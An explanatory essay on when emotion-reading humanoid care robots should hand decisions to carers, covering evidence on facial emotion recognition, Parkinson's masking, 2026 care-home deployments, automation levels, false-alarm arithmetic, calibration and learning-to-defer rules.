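# When emotion-reading humanoid robots should hand decisions to people in care

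## What affect-aware robots are and what it means for them to defer

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, with a head, torso and arms, on legs or wheels. Some humanoids carry software that estimates how a nearby person feels from their face, voice, posture or bodily signs such as heart rate. Researchers call a person's emotional state, such as distress, fear or calm, *affect*, and the software's guess at it is an *affect estimate*. A robot whose choice of action depends on such an estimate is an *affect-aware robot*, even if it feels nothing itself.

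Developers want to put these robots in care homes, hospitals and private homes, where they would work around people who are often frail, confused or upset. Here, *resident* means anyone who receives care, at home or in an institution, and *carer* means the professional or relative who looks after them. A robot could probably make some decisions about a distressed resident well enough alone, but it should leave others to a human, and somebody has to settle in advance which are which.

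### From a signal to an effect

When an affect-aware robot responds to someone, its sensors pick up signals, software turns the signals into an estimate of the person's affect, a control program uses the estimate to choose an action, and the action has some effect on the person. The sensors can then pick up the person's reaction. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Towards a Capability Taxonomy for Autonomous Robots in Affective Human–Robot Interaction*, fit much the same sequence to sense–plan–act, an old scheme in robotics. In their version, the robot perceives a person's inner state, plans a response and expresses it.

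In *Humanoid Robotics*, AlFayad, Sleiman and colleagues mention signals from depth cameras, microphones, touch-sensitive skin and heat sensors, along with cues such as tone of voice, gaze, the distance a person keeps and the timing of replies. They want robots to use several of these at once because a face alone is often ambiguous.

The face remains a common starting point. Engineers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan built a system that breaks a face down into "action units", small muscle movements around the eyes, nose and mouth, and maps combinations of them onto seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. In ECNS's *Researchers break robot 'emotional barrier'* (2026), a Chinese news report, the team's leader says that most systems label a frown with tightened eyelids as anger, whereas hers also checks for a slight lift of the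 lower lip, which would suggest underlying disgust. This kind of analysis produces a label or a set of scores, for instance fear 0.6, anger 0.3, calm 0.1.

AlFayad and colleagues offer simple rules for choosing the robot's actions. If the person seems hesitant, the robot slows down and asks for confirmation. If the person seems stressed, it talks less and puts safety first. If the person shows signs of discomfort, it keeps a greater distance. Because affective signals are easy to misread, they also recommend a fallback called "ask-before-act", in which the robot asks the person before it does anything.

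EIN Presswire's *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support*, a press release from early 2026, illustrates the whole chain in one short scene. A loud bang startles an elderly woman in a Shenzhen nursing home. A robot named An'an, shaped like a panda cub, turns slowly towards her and asks whether the noise frightened her. She pauses, pats it and smiles. The scene is promotional and the robot is not humanoid, but its question lets her correct a wrong guess.

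Errors can occur at any step in this chain, and better emotion recognition would prevent only some of them. A dim corridor degrades the signal, and even a good signal can be labelled wrongly. A robot can also label an emotion correctly but respond badly, as when it detects fear and moves closer to comfort a person who is frightened by its approach. Some designs also infer the cause of a feeling. Qazinform's *China tests a cyber panda to provide emotional support* reports that An'an's software may link an elderly resident's silence to loneliness, and play nostalgic music if the resident seems withdrawn. But the resident may be silent because they are tired or want quiet.

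### What a human-shaped body adds

A humanoid can raise an alarm like a door sensor and talk like a tablet, but it can also take a resident's hand, fetch a blanket, walk alongside her or stand in a doorway. A robot standing in a doorway keeps a resident in without touching her, and to her it may be no different from a lock. AlFayad and colleagues make the related safety point that a movement can stay within every limit on speed and force and still be abrupt, too close or badly timed.

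*Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026) also lists falls and loss of balance among a new class of dominant risks that existing standards for mobile and industrial robots do not cover well enough. Two-legged robots need constant control to stay upright, which complicates the use of a stop button. A wheeled robot that loses power generally stays where it is, but a walking one may collapse, possibly onto the person the button was meant to protect.

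Lemaignan and colleagues argue that a humanoid's gaze, tone and gestures lead people to judge its intentions as they judge each other's, and so to trust it before anyone has shown it to be reliable. People who credit a robot with understanding may step in late when it malfunctions. Their position paper reports no new experiment with residents or carers, but the concern applies directly to care. A carer who hears the robot's warm voice from the corridor may assume it is handling the situation, and a resident may tell it things believing that somebody will act on them.

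Robots can look more or less human, depending on their surface, face, limbs and how they move. Many of the care robots now available fall between the two extremes.

### What such robots do in care in 2026

Perhaps the most detailed recent account of care robots in use is an August 2026 article about Shenzhen Nursing Home, in southern China, in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. It describes one humanoid leading a small group through tai chi while other robots play Chinese chess with a resident and recite a poem. Wukong, a compact walking robot from the company UBTECH, listens to a woman's story about her youth, then briefly sums up her feelings and offers a few words of comfort. In the bedrooms, a wheeled humanoid called X Square 0755 delivers supplies, folds clothes and tidies tables. The home brought in its first robots in 2019, and its vice president, Wang Yuanyuan, says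 they now play a growing part in psychological counselling and daily companionship.

Of all these tasks, only Wukong's clearly depends on an estimate of how someone feels. Folding clothes does not, and a tai chi routine could run the same way whatever the group felt. If Wukong misjudges the woman's mood, it makes a clumsy remark with other people in the room.

In the article, X Square 0755's chores seem routine, but another robot, which climbs out of its box when a resident teases it for sleeping, had arrived that same morning. The newspaper gave no figures for how many hours the robots work, how many residents use them or how often staff have to step in. The claim that UBTECH's emotion model is right more than 90 percent of the time comes from the company itself. Li Junlan, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, told the paper that large-scale practical use was still developing.

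Elsewhere the gap between showing a robot and relying on it is wider:

- Kangbao, a 1.2-metre care robot with a round head and a square body, comes from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. It measures heart rate, blood pressure and temperature without contact and sorts people into 13 emotional states. Its developers say that one unit can monitor a whole floor of a care centre and send alerts about health risks, which brings it closer than the Shenzhen robots to a machine that calls for help. According to Xinhua's *New companion robot brings emotion recognition to elderly care in China*, published in April, trials with elderly users had yet to begin.
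- An'an's makers plan early clinical trials for patients with dementia, together with several Australian hospitals.
- The headline of Xinhua's *Robots taking over elderly care in China* (2026) promises a good deal. The item beneath it is about exoskeletons and stair-climbing machines on display at a trade exhibition in Guangzhou.
- Shenzhen itself has opened a "robot school", where companies collect data and train and test their machines, as Xinhua's *Shenzhen pushes embodied intelligent robots into real-world use* (2026) reports.

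The number of humanoids is growing fast. ECNS cites a research institute's projection of 62,500 domestic shipments in China in 2026, compared with expected sales of 18,000 Chinese-made units in 2025. Those figures cover every use and give little information about what happens after delivery. AlFayad and colleagues write that most humanoids remain in laboratories, controlled settings or staged showcases. Lemaignan and colleagues write that the software is still mostly at the prototype stage, and that developers often move the same code from factories to eldercare without systematic validation.

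So in a few homes, robots appear to provide daytime company and do light chores more or less routinely, with staff within earshot. None of these accounts describes a humanoid alone with a distressed resident at night, deciding what to do.

### Three in the morning

A hypothetical case in a care home puts the robot in that position. At 3 a.m., a resident with dementia is agitated and walking towards the front door. The only carer on duty is busy with another resident elsewhere in the building. An affect-aware humanoid in the hallway can reassure the agitated resident by speaking to her and perhaps walking with her, stand by and watch from nearby, or call the carer.

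The options overlap, since the robot can talk to the resident while it waits for an answer to a call. Each has a drawback. Reassurance may calm her, but a talking machine in a dark hallway may frighten her more. Standing by respects her freedom to walk about her own home, but only until she opens the door. A call may be unnecessary, and it may take the carer away from someone who needs her just as much.

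The robot can detect the resident's quick step, strained voice and half-lit face, and it has the time, but it probably can't tell why she is up. She may be in pain, looking for the toilet, or convinced that she is late for work. The carer might be able to tell at a glance because she knows the resident. The robot could also use its humanoid body to stand in front of the door, which is not one of the three options.

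### Deferring, and what resembles it

Suppose the robot could lead the resident back to her room, but its program lets the carer decide whether the resident goes to bed or sits up for a while. This is *deference*, which means leaving a decision to a human although the robot could make it. A robot that has no means of dealing with an agitated person is not deferring when it rings for the carer, because it has no decision to hand over.

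An *escalation* is a call by the robot for a human's attention. The condition that starts it, such as the resident's hand on the door handle, is the *trigger*. The call may not lead to any action, because the carer may look at her phone and judge that all is well, or she may never hear it.

A *handover* is the full process of transferring a situation from the robot to a human, called the *receiver*. It has four parts: a signal, information, acceptance and a change of control. For example, a carer's phone buzzes, and she reads who is at the door and how long that person has been there. She replies that she is coming, and when she arrives the robot stops talking and moves aside. Until then, the robot still has to handle the situation. What it does between the escalation and the receiver's response is its *waiting behaviour*, which may be all that the resident notices.

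In an *override*, a human intervenes without the robot asking. For example, a carer sees the robot standing too close to a frightened woman and orders it back.

Other behaviour, such as obedience, can look like deference. When the resident tells the robot to fetch her coat and it does, the robot carries out a decision she has already made, so it leaves no decision open for anyone. Obedience can even work against deference. If the carer should decide whether the resident goes out at 3 a.m., a robot that brings the coat helps to settle the matter without the carer.

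Refusal is also different from deferral. Suppose a resident asks the robot to open the door, and it declines and tells nobody. This looks cautious, but the robot has made the decision itself. If it had also called the carer, the refusal would only have kept the door closed while she decided.

In remote driving, a person elsewhere sees through the robot's sensors and steers it, for example across a kitchen to pick up a cup. This *remote operator* has control from the start, so the robot has no decision to hand over. It would be a handover if the robot started the task alone and brought in the operator partway through, as some household robots do.

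Affective robotics has little vocabulary for these distinctions so far. Sun and Wang group the abilities of such robots into perception, strategy, expression, sustainability and ethics. Their list includes recovering from failures and learning from humans, but it has no separate entry for passing a decision to a person.

### Levels of automation, and why one level is not enough

FAA's *Automation* (2003) defines automation in American aviation systems as a device independently performing a function that a person used to perform. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) divided automation into levels according to how much the machine does by itself. They were writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles when nobody could build a fully autonomous one, and for the near term they favoured modest computer assistance, with people doing the higher-level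 planning.

The scale became standard in the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it. It has ten levels, which would look roughly like this at the front door:

| Level | Division of work | At 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything without help | The carer notices the resident and goes to her |
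| 2 | The machine offers all the options | The carer's phone lists everything the robot could do |
| 3 | The machine narrows the options to a few | The phone lists two |
| 4 | The machine suggests one | The phone suggests reassurance |
| 5 | The machine carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The robot speaks once the carer taps "yes" |
| 6 | The machine allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The robot waits twenty seconds for a "no", then speaks |
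| 7 | The machine acts, then always informs the human | The robot speaks and sends the carer a note |
| 8 | The machine acts and informs the human if asked | The carer finds out if she checks |
| 9 | The machine acts and informs the human if it so decides | The carer finds out if the program rates the event as worth a message |
| 10 | The machine acts and ignores the human | The carer has no say and hears nothing |

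The human decides up to level 5, and the robot decides from level 7 on. Level 6 lies in between because the human's silence counts as consent.

Parasuraman and colleagues split automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A system can sit at a different level for each, so a single number, such as level 5, does not fully describe it. A night robot might watch the hallway and estimate affect entirely by itself but leave most choices of action to the carer. The four functions correspond closely to the chain from signal to action, but the model has no separate function for the last link, the effect on a person who may be soothed or terrified by what the robot does.

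Even within the choice of action, a single level fits badly. The same robot can speak a kind sentence and stand in a doorway within the same minute. It can stop talking if the sentence is a mistake, but it can't undo a fall if the resident tries to push past it. The quality of the robot's estimate also varies, for example between a well-lit chess table in the afternoon and a turned-away face at night.

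A designer can set the robot's level, but how that level works in practice depends largely on how many people are awake and free. At level 5, a carer whose hands are full doesn't give approval, and the resident walks out while the robot waits. At level 6, the same carer misses the twenty seconds allowed to object and the robot goes ahead, so it effectively runs at level 7. Parasuraman and colleagues warned in general terms that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and a carer who has to answer a robot's questions all night has a new task.

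The scale also includes only one human, but this case involves two, who may want different things. If the resident at the door counts as the human, she can approve her own departure at level 5.

A care home therefore needs a rule that sets the conditions under which the robot decides and those under which a human does. Such a rule is called a *deference boundary*. At the front door, for example, it might allow the robot to speak to the resident without asking anyone, forbid it from ever blocking her way, and require it to call the carer as soon as she reaches for the handle or her agitation passes some threshold. The robot can easily detect her reaching for the handle, but it can only apply the agitation threshold as reliably as it can estimate her affect.

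## What a reading of emotion can support

Suppose a robot's software analyses a resident's face and returns "sad, 0.8". That score could refer to her expression, with the corners of her mouth down and her inner eyebrows raised. It could also refer to what people watching her would say she feels, or to what she actually feels, which others can learn only from what she tells them or infer from her behaviour. These three often coincide, but a resident may smile at a night carer out of politeness while her hip hurts, or frown over a jigsaw puzzle so that everyone in the room thinks she is cross.

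The training data usually determine which of these the software estimates. Engineers train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on labelled images or recordings. If annotators labelled photographs of strangers, the classifier learns to predict what annotators would say. If the recordings show actors, it learns how people look when they act out an emotion such as fear. Labels from the people themselves are harder to get, because somebody has to interrupt them to ask what they feel, and a resident with advanced dementia may not be able to answer.

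Carers mostly want to know what the resident feels. Software that describes expressions well, or accurately predicts observers' judgments, helps them only as far as those expressions or judgments reflect what the resident feels.

### The case against reading faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It tested what it calls the common view, that each emotion has its own facial expression and anyone can infer the feeling from the face. For this to work with anger, scowls would have to be reliable, meaning that angry people usually scowl, and specific, meaning that people who aren't angry rarely do. Specificity matters a great deal for a robot, because it has to infer anger from the scowl it detects.

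The evidence that people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion is weak. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols that pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. During events that evoked an emotion, people made the expected face about 19 percent of the time on average, ranging from 15 to 25 percent across emotions. The intensity of the face correlated with measures of the emotion at about 0.32, where 1 is a perfect correlation. An earlier version of the analysis found the expected faces more often than chance for every emotion it covered except fear, which is a problem for a robot that is meant to notice frightened residents.

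Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often a face appears without the emotion. For example, people who are not happy can deliberately produce a "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Many researchers took this smile as a sign of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

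People asked to pose an emotion come much closer to the textbook expression than people who feel it. A classifier trained on posed faces may therefore do well when tested on them but much worse on the spontaneous expressions of people in care.

Barrett and colleagues also discuss studies of babies, which are relevant to dementia care because babies cannot say how they feel either. In one experiment, researchers gave infants a cookie, took it away and recorded a scowl, which they interpreted as anger. Years later, the same research group concluded that such movements went with unpleasantness and distress in general and were not reliable signs of anger. The later interpretation is less specific, but it may be all that a robot in a hallway needs. "Something is bothering her" is easier to defend than "she is angry" and is enough to justify a closer look.

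Faces still carry some information about emotion. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and frown when sad more often than chance would predict, but they argue that the meaning of a facial movement varies too much between situations, people and cultures for anyone to diagnose a feeling from it. Software could exceed the 19 percent, because a program may pick up slighter movements than the textbook face or use other signals.

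### Adding context and other signals

The usual reply to Barrett and colleagues is that a robot doesn't have to rely on the face. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, accept much of the criticism and call for research on how people express emotions with the whole moving body in context. *Visual and Textual Prompts in VLLMs for Enhancing Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that a model recognises emotions in video substantially better when it receives information about body posture, the scene and other people's emotions as well as facial movements.

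Context affects how people judge emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* is a study of photographs of actors performing detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also rated the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. Context helps a robot that has it right, for example one that heard the tray fall that startled a resident, but a mistake about the context will carry over into the robot's estimate of how she feels.

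There is also evidence that faces convey more about emotion than the older studies found. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. This seriously challenges strong scepticism about reading emotion from faces. But a robot has to respond to one person at a time, and a pattern that is clear across tens of thousands of videos can still leave frequent errors about individuals.

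*Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* (Romeo and Testolin, 2025) reports that AI models' ratings of emotional scenes correlated well with human ratings, although nobody had trained the models for the task. This finding has a similar limit. Human norms describe how people in general respond to a scene, but a resident who grew up in a war may respond quite differently to fireworks.

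### Observers and the people themselves

In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) compared a model's descriptions with observers' descriptions in one experiment and with people's own reports in another. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5, a vision-language model that takes video and text as input and answers in text. The experiments took place in a laboratory with two robots, neither of them humanoid, so the results bear only indirectly on care.

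For the comparison with observers, Hong and colleagues selected 36 clips from existing recordings of a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm, handing people materials for assembling and painting a wooden bird feeder. Sixty online annotators each watched three clips and described in a sentence or two what emotions the person was expressing. Two versions of Gemini described the same clips, as did an older type of system that combines a face classifier with an object detector and produces output such as "neutral person, scissors, chair".

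The researchers then converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between lists, which reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Similarity to the annotators' texts was 0.860 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.852 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.771 for the older system.

Much of Gemini's lead had little to do with recognising emotions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was limited to the older system's format of one emotion word from a list of seven and up to four objects, its score fell to 0.810. On the emotion word alone, it scored 0.808 and the face classifier scored 0.799, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Gemini was better at naming the relevant objects, and it probably also gained from writing sentences like the annotators'.

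Hong and colleagues also measured how positive or negative each text sounded. On average, the older system's output was 0.43 points more negative than the annotators' descriptions, which fits the common complaint that face classifiers mistake concentration for anger. Gemini 2.5 Flash's output was 0.58 points more positive than the descriptions, a larger gap. Hong and colleagues count this as better agreement because the annotators mostly saw neutral or positive states. In care, an overly positive reading may be the worse error. In one clip of a poor handover, an annotator saw concentration with some concern and slight anxiety, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash described a focused person with a serious, neutral demeanour.

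In the other experiment, 40 people filled candy bags with supplies that Temi, a wheeled service robot, brought them. On some deliveries the robot stopped too far away by design. Gemini 2.5 Flash described the person's reaction from a short video, and in one condition the robot used this description to adapt its apology. After each delivery, participants wrote down how they felt. Across 317 usable videos, the similarity between Gemini's descriptions and the participants' own was 0.693.

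IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that the model's accuracy "dropped significantly" against self-reports, and quoted Hong as saying that it "isn't a mind reader". The paper supports the direction of that claim, but the size of the drop is uncertain:

- The 0.860 and the 0.693 come from different tasks, robots and people, and the paper compares the two averages without a statistical test.
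- Participants described their feelings after the handover, so they may have misremembered or rationalised their first reaction, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.
- The scale has no obvious zero. If a bare list of objects and a one-word emotion can score 0.771 against annotators, then 0.693 does not mean that the model was right 69 percent of the time.
- Hong and colleagues did not ask observers to describe the candy-bag videos. A human watching them might have come no closer to what the participants wrote.

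Their explanation is still the most plausible one. The model had the same kind of information as an onlooker, so it could describe how people appeared better than how they felt. A newer model might match onlookers more closely, but it would be no better at detecting feelings that people don't show.

Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology, but Gemini's descriptions were not significantly closer to the feelings of those 31 than to the feelings of the other nine. Because nine people is a small group, the study could have missed a real difference. Even so, developers should be cautious about relying on customer satisfaction, because a resident may respond warmly to a robot's kind words even if it has misunderstood her. Gemini also took 6.8 seconds to respond, which is long enough for a resident to open a door.

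### What the developers' percentages cover

The developers of care robots report much better results. The team behind Kangbao, the small care robot from Chengdu, says it recognises 13 emotional states with more than 92 percent accuracy. The engineers in Wuhan claim 95 percent accuracy on seven basic emotions "in real-world scenarios", and 70 percent on 15 compound emotions such as "happily surprised". UBTECH claims over 90 percent for its U1 humanoids on more than 20 fine-grained emotions, according to *机器人产业掘金“情绪经济”* (2026), an article about the market for emotional products in the Chinese business newspaper 经济参考报.

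These figures are hard to evaluate without knowing whom the developers tested and who decided what each person really felt. Xinhua mentions "data validation" for Kangbao but names no test set or group of subjects. The 92 percent can't come from trials with elderly users, which had not yet begun. It matters how the developers determined the correct answers, because the robot's 13 states include tiredness and anxiety, which people can hide quite well. Kangbao also takes its physical measurements while the person stands still for 30 seconds, which an agitated resident heading for the front door is unlikely to do.

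ECNS gives no dataset or subjects for the Wuhan system either. "Real-world" could mean people in their homes, but in this field it often means internet photographs labelled by annotators. The 70 percent is called a "precision rate". In machine learning, precision usually means the share of a system's positive calls that are correct, while accuracy is the share of all its answers that are correct. It isn't clear which the team means. If it means accuracy, 70 percent is good, because guessing evenly among 15 categories would give about 7 percent. The team has begun trying its robots as companions for older people who live alone, and those trials could produce more relevant numbers.

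*TiagoCare*, a student project by Russo, Doku and Iannotti at Sapienza University of Rome, is more informative because it describes its tests. The students built emotion recognition for TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, and reported accuracies of 62 percent for faces, 69 percent for body poses and 97 percent for voices. The voice model's developers had measured the 97 percent on three collections of acted speech. The students then ran the whole system in simulated interactions with seven invented user profiles. A press release could quote the 97 percent accurately and still mislead readers about how well the robot would read real people's emotions.

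Cong Dachao, who directs household robot strategy at the appliance maker Haier, told 经济参考报 that understanding emotions, memory and reasoning are among the main weaknesses of today's companion robots.

### Faces that illness has changed

Most of the research so far concerns healthy people. In a care home, the link between feeling and expression may be weaker, and Parkinson's disease is the clearest example of why. Many people with the disease move their faces less, a symptom doctors call hypomimia or "masked face". *The Story behind the Mask*, a review of the condition, describes a range from less frequent blinking to a fixed expression.

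Facial masking is common even in early Parkinson's disease. In *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson's disease*, human raters found it in 45 percent of newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken medication for the disease, compared with 26 to 37 percent in earlier research. *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia* cites evidence that masking can precede diagnosis by up to ten years in people with a particular sleep disorder. Some residents may therefore have masked faces with nothing in their records to warn the staff or the robot.

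Livingstone, Vezer and colleagues (2016) recorded facial muscle activity while people watched others express emotions, in *Deficits in the Mimicry of Facial Expressions in Parkinson's Disease*. People normally copy such expressions slightly without meaning to. The 27 participants with Parkinson's, none of them depressed, responded more weakly than 28 people of similar age without the disease. Because the muscles themselves were less active, a better camera would recover only part of what a healthy face would show.

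A robot could misread a face masked by Parkinson's disease. It might label a man in pain as calm because his face barely moves, or a contented man as sad because he doesn't smile. People make the second mistake too, often confusing masking with depression, according to *Automated Computer Vision Assessment of Hypomimia in Parkinson Disease*. The confusion is understandable because depression is common in Parkinson's, but patients who aren't depressed also have masked faces.

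Using several signals helps less here than it would with healthy people, because Parkinson's disease also slows movement, stiffens the body and can make speech quieter and flatter. TiagoCare combines its estimates from face, voice and posture by majority vote, which works well when their errors have different causes. With this man, the disease might make all three estimates suggest calm, and the robot would treat their agreement as confirmation.

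The evidence on dementia and old age is less clear. *Automated Computer Vision Assessment of Hypomimia in Parkinson Disease* notes that cognitive disorders from neurodegenerative disease can affect how expressive people are, but the effect probably varies with the type and stage of dementia. A classifier trained on younger faces could plausibly mistake wrinkles and sagging skin for a frown. 陶, 邓 and 任 still list differences between groups and recognition accuracy among the field's open problems in *2025 年情感智能研究热点回眸*, a Chinese review of research from 2025. A developer who wants to sell to care homes should therefore report results for residents with Parkinson's disease and dementia separately, since a good average could hide poor results for both.

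In the study of newly diagnosed patients, software distinguished them from healthy people with 78 percent accuracy, using only video of their faces as they talked. So a program that can't read a resident's feelings from a masked face might still detect the mask, and the robot could then give the face less weight.

### Eight hundred readings a night

Even if a system performed as well on residents as its developers claim, it would raise many false alarms, because serious distress is rare compared with how often a robot checks for it. The following example illustrates this with assumed inputs.

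Robots in a care home take 800 readings of residents in one night. In 16 of them, or 2 percent, the resident is in serious distress. The system raises an alarm in 92 percent of those readings (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 92 percent of the others (its specificity).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious distress | about 15 | about 1 | 16 |
| No serious distress | about 63 | about 721 | 784 |

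About 15 of roughly 78 alarms are correct, or one in five. The general formula, with *p* for the share of readings in which there is distress, is:

share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

With the numbers above, this gives 0.0184 / (0.0184 + 0.0784), or about 0.19. The system misses only one case of distress, and when it raises no alarm, it is right more than 99 percent of the time. But a carer who answers every alarm finds nothing seriously wrong about 63 times in a night, and after a few such nights she may respond more slowly.

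The 92 percent here is similar to the figure claimed for Kangbao, but Kangbao's figure is for overall accuracy, which can be high even when a system is useless. In this example, a program that never raised an alarm would be 98 percent accurate and would miss all 16 cases.

The share of alarms that are correct depends most on specificity and the base rate, *p* in the formula. For half of the alarms to be correct, specificity would have to rise from 92 to about 98 percent. The home could instead keep the same software and use it only where distress is more common, such as with residents who are already out of bed and pacing. If 20 percent of those readings involved serious distress, about three in four alarms would be correct.

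A second check is worth much more if it uses a different source of information, such as asking the resident whether anything is wrong, than if it repeats the first reading. If the robot took a second reading each time and raised an alarm only when both were positive, there would be about 14 correct alarms and 5 false ones, provided that the errors in the two readings were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a classifier that mistakes a resident's resting face for distress will make the same mistake ten seconds later.

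### Confident and wrong

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by having the robot call a carer whenever its estimate of a person's emotion is uncertain. This requires reliable probabilities, so engineers check the model's *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the readings to which a well-calibrated model gives a 95 percent probability of "calm", about 95 percent are labelled "calm".

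But the label normally comes from observers. Suppose that the model gives a man with Parkinson's disease a 95 percent probability of "calm", and that this is perfectly calibrated to what observers would say about him. Suppose also that, because of his masked face, he is in distress in 30 percent of the moments when observers would call him calm, and in 90 percent of the moments when they wouldn't. These figures are again invented. The probability that he is in distress is then:

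0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.33

The man is in distress in one out of three readings in which the model is 95 percent confident that he is calm. A rule that calls a carer when confidence drops below, say, 70 percent would never apply to these readings. More labels from observers would not help, because the observers make the same mistake. To find the error, somebody would have to compare the model's output with what the man reports, or with the judgement of someone who knows how he behaves in pain.

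A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a particular group. If most residents have expressive faces, its probabilities may be right for the home as a whole but badly wrong for the few residents with less expressive faces. The probabilities may be wrong for everyone at night if the engineers checked them only on well-lit images.

Low confidence can also lead to unnecessary calls. A model may be unable to distinguish whether a resident is tired or bored, but neither would be a reason to fetch anyone. How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the robot would do next and how harmful a mistake would be.

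Low confidence is a useful sign of some problems, such as a dark hallway, a face turned away or a voice that doesn't fit the expression. It can't be the only trigger for handing a decision to a person, because it misses cases in which the model and an onlooker would make the same mistake. The robot can also hand over when a resident asks for someone or says that something hurts, without any affect estimate. And if the man's care plan states that his face doesn't show pain, the robot can disregard "calm, 0.95" and ask him how he is.

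## When handing over is better than acting

When deciding whether to hand a case to a carer, a robot should consider how likely she is to do better and how much trouble it would be to fetch her, as well as its own uncertainty and the harm a mistake would do. Engineers have worked on rules for weighing these factors since the 1950s, when they were building machines to read written characters. Researchers have tested modern versions on photographs, X-rays and short texts, so the results are only indirect evidence for a humanoid in a care home.

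### The option of not answering

Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of risk, giving separate weights to correct readings, errors and rejections, in which the machine gives no answer. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), he described the best rule for choosing what to reject. Researchers still call it Chow's rule, and call the possibility of giving no answer the *reject option*.

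In the simplest version, a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of *c*. If the machine's most probable answer has a probability *q* of being right, giving that answer has an expected penalty of 1 − *q*. The machine should therefore reject the case when 1 − *q* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *q* is less than 1 − *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and *c* = 0.2. The machine answers if either has a probability above 0.8 and otherwise rejects the case. Whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. If *c* were above 0.5, the machine would never reject a case, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

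*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. A case is ambiguous if the model can't determine the answer from the information it has, as when a resident frowns the same way in pain as when concentrating. More training data may not help, because the difference may not be visible. A case is novel if it is unlike anything in the training data, such as a face behind an oxygen mask. Chow's rule, which hands over a case when the model's highest score is too low, suits ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones, because a model can also give a high score to an unfamiliar face. The paper describes one remedy, a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before passing it to the classifier.

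According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities to give the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and a separate threshold for each class works better when the estimates are inaccurate. A care robot could, for instance, require a higher probability for "calm" than for "distressed" before acting on the label.

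### Comparing the robot with the carer

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, whoever deals with the case afterwards. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced this constant with the human's error on each case and called the method *learning to defer*. The model either answers or passes the case to a human, who may have information that the model lacks but may also be biased or inconsistent. The paper proved that the reject option is the special case in which the human does equally well on every case.

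Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under a reject rule, the doctor would get every case that might be one. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the model's answer. They apply the same reasoning to fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should hand the doctor fewer of that group's cases.

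Suppose a care-home robot is right 60 percent of the time about whether a quiet resident is in pain. A carer who has known him for years is right 85 percent of the time, and an agency worker on her first night is right 55 percent of the time. The robot should defer to the carer but not to the agency worker, although it is equally unsure in both cases. Asking the resident might be better than relying on any of these guesses, but a deferral rule compares only the options its designers included.

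Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, expressed the aim as a single loss for the human and the model together:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the input, such as a few seconds of video, and y is the right answer. The model's answer is h(x) and the human's is m. The deferral rule r(x) is 0 if the model decides and 1 if the human does. Each 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. L is therefore the share of cases in which whoever decides is wrong.

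To find the best rule, take one input at a time. If the model decides, it should give its most probable answer, and it will be wrong with probability 1 − *q*. If the human decides, she will be wrong with probability 1 − *a*, where *a* is her chance of being right on inputs like this one. Her error is no larger than the model's when 1 − *a* ≤ 1 − *q*, which simplifies to:

defer when *a* ≥ *q*

The model should defer whenever the human's chance of being right is at least as high as its own. A model that is 95 percent sure should defer to someone who is right 97 percent of the time.

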